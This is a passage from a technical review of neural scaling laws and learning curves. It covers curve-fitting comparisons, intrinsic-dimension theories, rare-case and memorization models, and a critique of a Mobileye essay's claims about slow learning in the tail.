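|---|---|
| Power law with a floor and a shifted starting point | 5.95 |
| S-curve with a floor | 6.08 |
| No further change | 6.34 |
| Power law with a floor | 7.26 |
| Logarithm | 9.58 |
| Power law without a floor | 10.32 |
| Straight line in n | 14.10 |

The S-curve in the table is the formula from the worked example. Mohr and colleagues name it the best overall because it won their pairwise statistical tests, although the shifted power law has a slightly better average rank. The logarithm came thirteenth and the power law without a floor fourteenth. Neither can level off above zero, which appears to matter more than the choice between them. When the fit could use 80 percent of the available data, predicting no further change beat every formula, because many curves had already flattened.

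These results come from tabular data and learning programs with default settings. Only one of the 20 programs was a neural network with several layers. Large networks trained on images or text rarely plateau within the measured range, so a formula without a floor may do better there than it did in this comparison.

Hoiem and colleagues tested image networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They fitted curves to the error at some training set sizes and predicted the error at others. With a power law that included a floor, their predictions were off by 1.04 points on average, compared with 1.42 when they fixed the exponent at 0.5, the value that learning theory often suggests. They did not try a logarithm. They also found that small changes in the measurements could shift the fitted floor and exponent considerably, even when the curve hardly moved.

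All these formulas assume that more data helps. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested that assumption in *LCDB 1.1* with 32 learning programs and up to 265 datasets, increasing the training set by about 9 percent at a time. In the main part of the collection, about 15 percent of the error curves either rose significantly somewhere or bent the wrong way, for example by dropping suddenly after a plateau. The same tests found these problems in about 8 percent of the curves in the older collection. Some errors peaked and then fell again, while others rose and had not come back down by the largest training size.

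Over the whole collection, the rate was 1.5 percent for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, 28 percent for a standard neural network, and 74 percent for TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's default settings do not suit small datasets. Putting all input columns on a common scale removed most of the irregularities in the standard network.

The typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times as large on irregular curves as on regular ones, and the other two formulas Yan and colleagues tried gave similar results. They tried only formulas that had done well in the earlier contest, so their work doesn't help compare power laws with logarithms. It does suggest measuring error at several training set sizes before fitting any formula, since two or three widely spaced points can miss a peak or a sudden drop.

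## Mathematical explanations from the dimension of the inputs

Hestness and colleagues measured exponents from about 0.07 for word prediction to 0.35 for photographs, but fitting an exponent doesn't explain its value. The oldest explanation is geometric. A network uses its training examples to answer new cases. When inputs can vary in many independent ways, most new cases are far from every example, even with a huge training set. More data brings the nearest example closer, but slowly.

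### The distance to the nearest example

Suppose n examples lie scattered evenly in a cube with sides of length 1, in d dimensions. A smaller cube with sides of length r takes up a share r^d of the volume, so it contains about n r^d examples. That number is 1 when

r = n^(−1/d)

so r is roughly the distance from a new case to the nearest training example. Halving it takes 2^d times the data.

| Dimensions | Distance r with a million examples | Data needed to halve r |
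|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.25 | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | 0.50 | about 1 million times |
| 100 | 0.87 | about 10^30 times |

In 100 dimensions, a cube that holds one of the million examples is 87 percent as wide as the whole space, so even the nearest example is far away.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives a learning curve from this distance, r. Suppose the right answer changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. A program that copies the answer of the nearest example is then wrong by at most an amount proportional to r. Its squared error is at most proportional to r², which shrinks as n^(−2/d). If the program also gets the local slope right, the remaining error comes only from the curvature of the true function. That error shrinks as r², and the squared error as r⁴, or n^(−4/d). Both curves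 are power laws whose exponent is a small number divided by d.

A large d can therefore produce a curve that looks logarithmic. With 100 dimensions, a squared error that falls as n^(−4/d) falls as n^(−0.04), and this exponent is small enough that the power law looks like a straight line when plotted against ln n.

### The best possible rate for a smooth function

Copying the nearest example is a crude method, and a better one might need less data. In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone proved a limit that applies to every method. He assumed that the answers in the training set contain random noise and that the true function has s bounded derivatives. The number s measures smoothness: s = 1 limits how steep the function can be, and s = 2 also limits how sharply it can bend. The lowest squared error that any method can guarantee for all such functions shrinks as

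n^(−2s/(2s+d))

where n is again the number of examples and d the number of dimensions.

The formula comes from a trade-off between two errors. To estimate the answer at some point, a method pools the examples within a distance r, of which there are about n r^d. Pooling reduces the squared error from noise to about 1/(n r^d). But examples further away have different right answers, which adds a squared error of about r^(2s). A larger r reduces the first error and increases the second. The best choice of r makes them equal, so r^(2s+d) = 1/n, and the remaining error r^(2s) shrinks at Stone's rate.

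| Smoothness s | Exponent, d = 10 | Data to halve the error, d = 10 | Exponent, d = 100 | Data to halve the error, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 64 times | 0.020 | about 2 × 10^15 times |
| 2 | 0.29 | 11 times | 0.038 | about 67 million times |
| 5 | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.091 | about 2,000 times |
| 50 | 0.91 | about 2 times | 0.50 | 4 times |

Extreme smoothness can make up for many dimensions. Without noise there is nothing to average out, and the exponent becomes 2s/d. For s = 2 that is 4/d, the same as for a program that matches local slopes. In 100 dimensions this exponent is 0.040 without noise and 0.038 with it, so the noise makes little difference.

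Stone's rate is a guarantee for the worst function of a given smoothness. A method may do far better on the functions people want to learn, and neural networks do. For pictures of 3,072 numbers and s = 2, Stone's rate gives an exponent of 0.0013, so halving the error would take more than 10^230 times the data. With the exponent of 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues measured on photographs, which contain even more numbers, it takes about seven times the data. Recognizing photographs must therefore be much easier than learning an arbitrary smooth function of all their pixels.

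### New cases outside the training examples

The same geometry undermines the common view that a network answers a new case by blending the examples around it. Such blending requires the new case to lie inside the training set's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every example. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that this almost never happens when the data have more than about 100 dimensions.

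To see why, suppose each example consists of d independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, a new case typically lies about √d from the center, which is 10 for 100 dimensions. The lengths that the training examples extend in the direction of the new case follow the same bell curve, and the largest of n such lengths is about √(2 ln n), or roughly 5 for a million examples. With 100 dimensions and a million examples, the new case therefore extends about twice as far in its own direction as any training example, so it lies outside the hull. Reaching that far would take around e^(d/2) training examples, which is 22,000 in 20 dimensions and 5 × 10^21 in 100.

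Networks nevertheless do well on such cases, and Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun concluded that lying inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will succeed. This is less surprising if we consider a circle, where a new point always lies outside the convex hull of the others, even if it has a very close neighbor on each side. Learning depends on the distance to those neighbors.

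### Intrinsic dimension and the 4/d rule

The circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although each of its points has two coordinates. Mathematicians use the word manifold for curves, surfaces and their equivalents in higher dimensions. If real photographs lie on or near a manifold with few dimensions, then the d in the distance formula should be the intrinsic dimension, not the number of pixels. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that the intrinsic dimension of standard image collections is far smaller than the pixel count.

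Experiments on artificial data confirm that adding coordinates does not by itself make data harder to learn. The forum post *Investigating neural scaling laws emerging from deep data* tested a nearest-example program on data with a predicted exponent of 0.5. The measured exponent was 0.49, and storing the data in more coordinates did not change the result.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, apply the argument to neural networks. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which makes their output piecewise linear, so they can match the target function's local slopes. A network with N parameters can divide the manifold into about N pieces, each about N^(−1/d) wide. The squared error then falls as N^(−4/d). Cross-entropy approaches its minimum at the same rate, because near the minimum it grows with the square of the error in the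 predicted probabilities.

Here N counts parameters, not training examples. Bahri and colleagues make the corresponding argument for data by imagining a straight piece around every training example, and arrive at the same prediction for the learning curve of a very large network:

α ≈ 4/d

Sharma and Kaplan regard 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, which should equal 4/d for a typical function and exceed it for an unusually simple one. For example, if the function is a sum of parts that each depend on different inputs, a network can learn the parts separately, and d is then the dimension of the largest part.

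A network that is small compared with its training set should behave differently, because its parameters settle towards the best values for a network of its size, and random differences between training sets affect them less as n grows. Bahri and colleagues predict that the loss then approaches the lowest value the network can reach with an exponent of 1, whatever the dimension of the data, and they confirmed this with networks of about 1,000 parameters. This may partly explain why the translation networks of fixed size had larger exponents than the curve of best networks.

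### Tests on artificial data

Testing the rule requires data of known dimension. Sharma and Kaplan generated such data with a "teacher", a network with random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of different sizes to reproduce the teacher's answers. The number of inputs sets the dimension, and 4/α rose in proportion to it. Bahri and colleagues varied the number of training examples instead, and the exponents again closely matched 4/d.

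The dimension of real data is not known in advance, so Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the numbers that a trained network computes just before its output. For each input, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbor by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds t is t^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in 10 dimensions, and 1.007 in 100. High dimensions are hard to measure because the estimate depends on tiny differences in distance.

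### Tests on images and text

Results on standard image datasets were mixed. Sharma and Kaplan found fair agreement for small image classifiers when they varied the number of parameters. Bahri and colleagues varied the number of training images instead and called the relationship with intrinsic dimension "less clear".

They also changed the data directly by adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10, which strongly affected the exponent. This fits the theory, since independent noise in every pixel spreads the pictures out in many new directions. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader groups changed the error but did not visibly change the exponent. That result is harder to reconcile with Sharma and Kaplan's view that the relevant manifold depends on the task as well as the data. A network that only has to tell animals from vehicles can ignore many differences that matter for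 telling a leopard from a tiger, so we might expect a lower dimension and a larger exponent.

For language models, the rule holds only as a lower limit on the exponent. The measured parameter exponent of about 0.076 corresponds to 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan estimated the intrinsic dimension at 90 or more. That estimate puts the lower limit at 0.044 or less, which is below the measured exponent. They suggest that no single layer of the network may contain the whole manifold in compressed form, in which case their estimate of the dimension would be too high.

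Inferring a dimension from a measured exponent is even less certain. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) derives an exponent of 2/d rather than Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d, which halves every dimension inferred this way. The choice of floor affects the inferred dimension more, as the data exponents in the previous section show.

| Measured data exponent | Dimension if α = 2/d | Dimension if α = 4/d |
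|---|---|---|
| Word prediction, no floor: 0.066 | 30 | 61 |
| Language models, fitted floor: 0.366 | 5 | 11 |
| Image classification, cross-entropy: 0.35 | 6 | 11 |

On this evidence, estimates of the intrinsic dimension of text range from 5 to 61. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* treats such numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates because a measured exponent also depends on how well training went and how well the data covered the possible inputs.

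### An effective dimension of two or three

Bisla, Saridena and Choromanska (2021), in *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs*, use a simpler model for error rates. They assume that a network makes no mistakes on its training examples. For a new case, the chance of a mistake grows in proportion to the distance to the nearest training example, measured between the network's internal descriptions of the two, until it reaches certainty at a distance δ. The error rate then falls as

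error ≈ constant / (δ n^(1/d))

To find d, they compressed the network's internal description of each picture to one number, then two, then three and so on, until adding more no longer improved accuracy. Two numbers were enough for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, and three or four for ImageNet. A network that steers a car from camera images needed only one.

For ImageNet with d = 3, the formula gives an exponent of 0.33, close to the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured for the error rate in image classification. The predicted curves also matched the measured ones well, except for the smallest training sets. But Bisla and colleagues chose δ to fit the curve on up to half of the data, so only the last doubling tests the prediction. Over one doubling, the error falls by 21 percent if d is 3 and by 16 percent if d is 4, a small difference. The ImageNet experiment also violated one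 of the assumptions, because the network still made mistakes on its training images.

The effective dimension also depends on the network. On handwritten digits, a network with a single hidden layer had an effective dimension of 5 with 10 units in that layer, 4 with 20, and 2 with 50 or more. This kind of dimension describes how a trained network represents the data, so nobody can measure it from the images before training.

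### Particle collisions, where the dimension is known

Some real problems in physics have a dimension that is known beforehand. Physicists calculate a quantity called the squared amplitude to help determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. The calculation can be very slow, so they train networks to approximate it. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 kinds of collision in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, with training sets of 10 to about a million examples. The training answers come from exact formulas and contain almost no noise.

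If a collision produces f particles, the amplitude depends on 3f − 4 independent numbers, because each particle has three components of momentum and conservation of energy and momentum removes four degrees of freedom. With three outgoing particles, the input dimension is therefore 5, and the rule gives a minimum exponent of 0.8. For one such collision, which produces a Higgs boson and two top quarks, the measured data exponents were 1.7 to 1.9, depending on network size. For a collision with four outgoing particles, the minimum was 0.5 and the measured exponent was 0.94.

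In general, the exponents fell as the number of outgoing particles rose, regardless of particle type, and stayed above the minimum. Bahl and colleagues had expected them to exceed the minimum because a network can capture some of the curvature around each example as well as the slope.

The exceptions were collisions with only two outgoing particles, whose exponents were lower than the trend would suggest. Bahl and colleagues suspect that sharp peaks in these amplitudes are the cause, because a straight piece approximates the function badly near a peak. In two dimensions, a larger share of the examples lies close to a peak. The 4/d rule assumes a smooth function, so a low dimension does not help much if the function is not smooth.

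*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) makes a similar point with turbulence. In a turbulent fluid, the difference in velocity between two nearby points grows roughly as the cube root of the distance between them, so velocity has no definite slope anywhere. For a function that changes as r^h over a distance r, the paper multiplies the usual exponent, 4/d, by h. Turbulence has an h of about 1/3, so its exponent is a third of the usual value. Even 4h/d may be too large, because straight pieces have no advantage over flat ones when there is no slope to match, and for flat pieces the distance argument gives 2h/d.

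### Inputs built from parts

A rival account puts less weight on the dimension of the inputs and more on their hierarchical structure. For example, a street scene contains cars, a car contains wheels, and a wheel contains edges and curves. In 2023, Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues studied an artificial version of this structure called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each class consists of a few parts, each part consists of a few smaller parts, and so on through L levels down to the visible pieces. Each part can also appear in m interchangeable versions, much as a word has synonyms.

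A deep network can learn such data by identifying which groups of small pieces are interchangeable. Interchangeable groups appear with the same classes equally often, and the network can detect this once it has enough examples to distinguish the pattern from chance. This takes roughly as many examples as the number of classes times m^L.

Suppose there are 10 classes and five levels, each part splits into two, and every part has four versions. An input then has 32 visible pieces. The network needs about 10 × 4^5 (about 10,000) examples, although the model can generate about 5 × 10^19 different inputs. Adding a level doubles the number of pieces to 64 but only quadruples the number of examples needed. That number grows as a power of the number of pieces, whereas the nearest-example argument gives exponential growth.

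Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, found the same kind of moderate growth for diffusion models, which generate pictures or text by removing noise step by step. He also showed that very wide image networks can avoid the slow improvement associated with high-dimensional inputs when the right answer depends on small patches of the input, because they can adapt to the size of the patches. His theory of layered data predicts an abrupt change during generation, which he observed in both images and text. This observation supports the idea that real data are layered, but it does not test the predicted amount of training data.

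The two accounts overlap, since Sharma and Kaplan's rule for sums of separate parts already allows structure to reduce the relevant dimension. But the layered model describes how much data a network needs before it can learn the task, while the 4/d rule describes how quickly its error falls afterwards. The closest counterpart to the 4/d rule is the 2026 work on language by Cagnetta and colleagues, which derives the exponent from the statistical links between distant words, with a formula that contains no intrinsic dimension.

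### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 23 hours, 20 + 5 is 2. For each of eight clocks with between 23 and 113 hours, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, trained small networks on half of the possible sums and tested them on the other half.

This task has a known exact solution, which places the hours at equal intervals around one or more circles. Each hour's two nearest neighbors are then equally far from it, so the ratio that Sharma and Kaplan use to estimate dimension is 1 everywhere, and their method can't produce an estimate. Adding a little noise produces one, but it depends on the amount of noise. In one trained network, the method estimated 68 dimensions for points in a 64-dimensional space.

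Kam and colleagues then varied the network's width, the number of units in its internal layer. The test loss fell exponentially towards a floor. In their fit, adding six units roughly halved the loss above the floor at any width. Under a power law, each halving would have required multiplying the width by a fixed factor. The exponential curve explained 98 to 99.5 percent of the variation in the loss, compared with 86 to 91 percent for a power law with a floor.

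This is a counterexample to Sharma and Kaplan's original version of the theory, which concerned network size. Kam and colleagues kept the share of sums in the training set fixed in these runs and did not measure how loss changes with the number of training examples, n. Clock arithmetic is also unusual because a short exact rule covers every case, which few people would expect of photographs or traffic.

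They also mention an earlier result that may be more worrying for the theory. In a one-dimensional regression problem, the rule gives a minimum exponent of 4, but the measured exponent was 1. The rule assumes that training finds a good arrangement of the straight pieces, which real training may not do.

### Bounds and forecasts

If 4/d is the smallest exponent to expect, a dataset with more than 40 dimensions could have an exponent below 0.1, but it need not. Succi and colleagues read too much into this lower limit when they conclude that any such dataset must have an exponent below 0.1, and that further scaling of language models is therefore unsustainable. In the particle collisions, the measured exponents were about twice the minimum. Language models may well have small exponents, but the evidence for that comes from training runs, not from this theorem.

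Geometric explanations also leave out the network's design. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) note that exact theories of learning mostly cover simplified models, because every detail of the design, data and training procedure can affect the result. Their approximate method starts from the probability that a network with random parameters already gives nearly the right answers. The lower this probability, the more examples training needs. The probability depends on the design, so two designs can need different amounts of data for the same task.

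Bahl and colleagues calculated how much relying on the lower limit would overestimate the data needed. They wanted to know how many examples would bring the loss down to 0.001 for one collision with four outgoing particles. They trained two networks, on 100 and 320 examples, in less than four minutes of computing time. The losses of 0.123 and 0.042 imply an exponent of 0.94 and a requirement of about 17,000 examples, which matched the measured curve. Extrapolating from the same 320 examples with the theoretical minimum exponent of 0.5 would have given 560,000, about 30 times too many. The forecast from two small runs worked because the data were almost free of noise and the networks were already past the guessing stage at 100 examples.

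## Mathematical explanations from rare cases

The geometric explanations assume that a network can use one example to answer similar cases, but some cases resemble no others. Knowing thousands of other English surnames does not help anyone guess that "Cholmondeley" is pronounced "Chumley". If a network can learn such cases only by training on them, its error is the share of test cases it has not yet learned, and its learning curve depends on how often rare cases occur.

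### A program that only remembers

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a program that stores every training example with its label. It gives the stored label for any case it has met before and fails on every other case. Number the kinds of case from the most common to the rarest, and let p_i be the frequency of the i-th. The chance that n examples contain no case of kind i is (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected error is the sum, over all kinds, of

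p_i (1 − p_i)^n

Statisticians call this sum the expected missing mass. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, trace interest in it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. The missing mass is easy to estimate because it is roughly the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by n. If 200 kinds appear exactly once among 1,000 examples, about 20 percent of new cases will be of a kind absent from those examples.

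In many datasets, frequency falls as a power of rank, so that p_i is proportional to i^(−β). This is a Zipf distribution, and a smaller β means a heavier tail. After n examples, the program has probably met every kind with a frequency above about 1/n, which means the first n^(1/β) kinds. The frequencies of all kinds beyond rank i add up to an amount proportional to i^(1−β). Putting the two together gives

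error ∝ n^(−(β−1)/β)

For β = 2, the exponent is 0.5, and halving the error takes four times as much data. For β = 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, and halving the error takes 32 times as much. The table gives the expected error in both cases.

| Training examples | Error, β = 2 | Error, β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 17% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 6.8% |

An error of 0.1 percent takes about 480,000 examples in the first case and about 1.5 quadrillion in the second.

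Hutter calls the program "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, since it can't generalize from one case to another, but believes it captures a true reason for the power laws. For language, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects word frequencies to learning curves in more steps. A text's vocabulary grows as a power of its length, much as the number of kinds seen grows as n^(1/β). The argument also assumes that the total uncertainty in a passage grows in the same way.

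The formula counts every mistake equally. Zhao and Ren allow a case's contribution to total error to differ from its frequency. If frequency falls as i^(−ζ) and the contribution falls as i^(−β), the exponent is (β − 1)/ζ. For example, frequencies might fall as i^(−2) while contributions fall only as i^(−1.5), because mistakes on rarer cases do more harm. The exponent is then 0.25 instead of 0.5, and halving the total error takes 16 times as much data.

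### Tails too heavy for a power law

As β approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero. At exactly 1, the frequencies of infinitely many kinds would add up to infinity, which is impossible. Frequencies proportional to 1/(i ln² i) fall just fast enough to avoid this. The total frequency beyond rank i is then proportional to 1/ln i. After n examples the program has met roughly the first n/ln² n kinds, and the logarithm of that number is close to ln n when n is very large. The error therefore falls as

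error ≈ c/ln n

where c is a constant. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* proves a general theorem that includes this result. In such a tail, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), almost every kind that appears in the sample appears only once.

On this curve, halving the error requires squaring the number of examples n, so going from a million to a trillion examples halves it once, and going to 10^24 halves it again. A power law fitted to a short stretch of the curve would have an exponent of 1/ln n, which is about 0.07 at a million examples and 0.04 at a trillion. Because the exponent keeps shrinking as n grows, the error eventually falls more slowly than under any power law.

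The curve c/ln n also differs from a − b ln n, which is a straight line when plotted against ln n. If the error is 6 percent at a million examples, the curve gives 5.1 percent at ten million. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at 10^13 examples, where the curve still gives 2.8 percent.

Hutter's formula produces a straight line if frequencies fall exactly as 1/i and the number of kinds is finite. With a million kinds, the expected error is 63 percent after 1,000 examples, 47 percent after 10,000, 31 percent after 100,000 and 15 percent after a million. Each tenfold increase in examples lowers the error by 16 points, because the kinds ranked from i to 10i have the same total frequency whatever i is. The line ends when the program starts to run out of new kinds. At ten million examples the error is 2.6 percent, and after that it falls exponentially.

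Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, found a similar line for a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. They assumed a vocabulary of d words with frequencies falling as 1/i, which is roughly true of ordinary text. After t steps of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters a little at a time, the share of the reducible error that remains is about

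1 − ln t / ln d

This curve is log-linear in training steps, not in examples, because every step uses the whole dataset. Still, it shows that a long tail can produce a true logarithm, not just a shallow power law that resembles one.

### Skills in order of usefulness

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a task like predicting text breaks up into many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Continuing a numbered list might be one quantum, and recalling a particular fact another. In this theory, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

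Suppose the k-th quantum helps with a share of cases proportional to k^(−β). The reducible loss left after learning K quanta is then proportional to K^(−(β−1)). If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, β − 1 is also the exponent for network size. If a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum, the data exponent is (β − 1)/β, as in Hutter's model. Needing 50 examples instead of one multiplies the data requirement by 50 at every level of error but does not change the exponent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeated passes through the same text do not add rare skills that the text lacks, so the examples have to be new.

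Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, where the frequency of the i-th most common subtask was proportional to i^(−1.4). In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss across subtasks fell as a smooth power law. The loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45 in training steps, compared with a predicted 0.29, because the number of steps needed to learn a subtask of frequency p scaled as p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1).

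The evidence from real language models is weaker. Researchers grouped 10,000 of a small model's predictions by how similarly each would change the model's parameters, and treated the groups as quanta. Group size fell with rank as a power law with exponent β = 1.24, while the theory implied 1.08. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same method gave 1.1 on the artificial task, where the right answer was 1.4. That much uncertainty makes the measurement useless for planning, because halving the reducible loss takes about 36 times the data if β is 1.24 and about 8,500 times if β has the theory's value.

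Most individual predictions also improved gradually as networks grew. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta contribute to each prediction, but they acknowledge that learning may simply be smooth. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the quanta found this way often don't correspond to recognizable skills, and that the theory treats skills as independent even though some build on others.

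A separate test is whether the data exponent equals s/(1 + s), as predicted, where s is the exponent for network size. Michaud and colleagues found published results "too messy" to settle the matter, but noted that Hoffmann's language-model exponents fitted this formula slightly better than a rule that the two exponents are equal. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues reverses that comparison. Its size exponent is 0.348, so the formula predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366, which is much closer to the size exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quanta model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes an alternative model in which a network learns skills one after another and the exponents for steps and size are therefore equal.

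### How often a network must see a case

Real networks do not follow the rule that a case is known as soon as it has been seen. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through the pretraining of language models and found that models learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer in a stretch of training and forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

The required number of appearances can fall during training. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained networks on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits, with the i-th most common string appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/i. The strings had no internal pattern, so the networks could only memorize them. Rarer strings needed fewer appearances because the networks became better at memorizing as training went on. After a switch to a fresh set of strings, the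 largest one-layer network memorized some of them from a single appearance.

In networks with 12 layers, the number of appearances needed fell as i^(−0.7). A string 100 times as rare therefore took only about four times as many training steps, compared with 100 times under the fixed-number rule. This held only up to a certain rank, which was higher for larger networks. Random strings are an extreme case, and the result may not carry over to text or driving, where memorizing competes with learning general patterns.

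A power-law learning curve does not by itself show that rare cases are responsible. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained neural networks to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points joined by random links. All the points were about equally common, and nothing in the data followed a power law. The loss still fell toward a floor as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. A neural network on this task has to estimate many probabilities from noisy samples, and making those estimates more accurate also takes more data.

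### Noise from ambiguous labels

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an essay published by the driving-technology company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that ambiguity in common cases makes rare ones harder to learn. A driver on a clear road can often choose between several safe actions, but a recording contains only the one the driver took.

In the model, 90 percent of training examples belong to one common type, and their labels are chosen by coin flip. The other 10 percent are spread over many rare cases with fixed labels, and the frequency of the i-th case falls as i^(−β). A network with one hidden layer learns by plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each example.

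Every appearance of a rare case pushes the parameters in a direction that helps the network learn it. If the case has frequency p, it appears about pT times in T steps, so the useful pushes add up to an amount proportional to pT. The common examples keep pushing too, even after the network has correctly learned that both labels are equally likely, because each example shows only one of them. With inputs of d dimensions, only about 1/√d of such a push falls along the direction the rare case needs. These pushes are random and partly cancel, so their total grows as √(T/d). The ratio of signal to noise is

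pT / √(T/d) = p √(Td)

To learn the case reliably, the network needs this ratio to be at least about 1, which requires

T ≳ 1/(d p²)

A case ten times as rare therefore needs 100 times as many steps, whereas a program that remembers everything needs only ten times as many. This halves the exponent of the learning curve, to (β − 1)/(2β). The table compares the two models for a hundredfold reduction in error.

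| Learner | Exponent, β = 2 | Data needed, β = 2 | Exponent, β = 1.25 | Data needed, β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect memory | 0.5 | 10^4 times | 0.2 | 10^10 times |
| Noisy gradient descent | 0.25 | 10^8 times | 0.1 | 10^20 times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe β = 2 as a moderate tail, like that of natural language, but word frequencies have a much heavier tail, with β close to 1. They do not measure β for driving.

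### How far the noise argument reaches

The halved exponent comes from the training method. The essay's mathematics does not support its claim that slow learning is due to "fundamental information-theoretic limits", because the rare cases in the model have unambiguous labels and a single example contains everything needed to learn one. Hutter's program would learn each case from its first example and ignore the coin flips. Hutter also analyzed noisy labels, using a program that averages the labels it has seen for each case. The noise added an error term that shrinks as 1/n for squared error, but it did not change the exponent due to the tail.

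More dimensions speed up learning here because they spread the noise more thinly, whereas under the geometric explanations they usually slow it down. For a case that occurs once in a million examples, the formula requires a billion steps if d is 1,000, ten million if d is 100,000, and a million if d is a million, ignoring constant factors. A million steps is about as many as it takes for the case to appear once. The noise slows learning only for cases with a frequency below about 1/d.

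Large networks rarely use plain gradient descent. Most use Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Kunstner and Bach studied a simplified stand-in for Adam and found that, when frequencies fall as 1/i, the number of steps it needs grows as the square root of the vocabulary size, while the number gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. Their model has no random noise during training, so it does not test Mobileye's argument directly, but it shows that the training method can matter a lot. Nguyen and colleagues did use Adam and found that the number of steps grew only as about p^(−0.3), far more slowly than p^(−2), but their data had no common cases with coin-flip labels.

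Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks do even worse because noise builds up from layer to layer, but they report no training runs. The closest experiment is in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026). Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues inserted a rare artificial task into the training text of language models and measured how closely the parameter changes caused by ordinary text lined up with the direction needed to learn the rare task. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the result was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a network of 20 million parameters and almost exactly 0 (± 0.02) in one of a billion.

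This supports part of the Mobileye argument, since common examples did interfere with rare ones in the small network. In a simpler set of tasks, Huang and colleagues saw small networks learn a rare task and forget it before it next appeared, while larger ones retained enough to build on. But the interference shrank as networks grew, which counts against the idea that large practical systems must do worse than the toy model. The effect of depth remains an open question, because the larger language models were mainly wider, and all but the smallest had 16 layers.

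Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends by directing readers to the company's tool for getting around the problem. This doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check how the essay uses other people's results.

### The example of 10^20 times the data

To show how much data slow learning can require, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider reducing an error from 10^(−2) to 10^(−4). With an exponent of 0.1, this takes 100^10, or 10^20, times as much data. They say the exponent is below 0.1 in the "Chinchilla law", the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models, but the published data exponent is 0.285 and the corrected one is 0.366. Cutting the reducible loss a hundredfold takes about 10 million times as much data with the published exponent and about 300,000 times as much with the corrected one. Other studies of language models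 report exponents below 0.1, such as 0.066 for word prediction, but their fits have no term for irreducible loss.

The example also treats a language model's loss as if it were an error rate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) interprets the loss floor as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next word that remains even for a perfect predictor. Besiroglu and colleagues put that floor at 1.82, so the total loss can never come close to 10^(−2), let alone 10^(−4). A car's error rate is a different quantity, and its exponent has to come from measurements of driving.

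## Observations of how often web-trained models have seen a concept

If rare cases slow learning, a network should do worst on concepts that are rare in its training data. Researchers can check this without training a new model for every dataset size, by counting how often each concept occurs in one trained model's data and comparing the counts with the model's scores. The scores often lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the count. All the points come from one network, so the line is not a learning curve, which would compare networks trained on datasets of different sizes.

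### Counting concepts in captions and pictures

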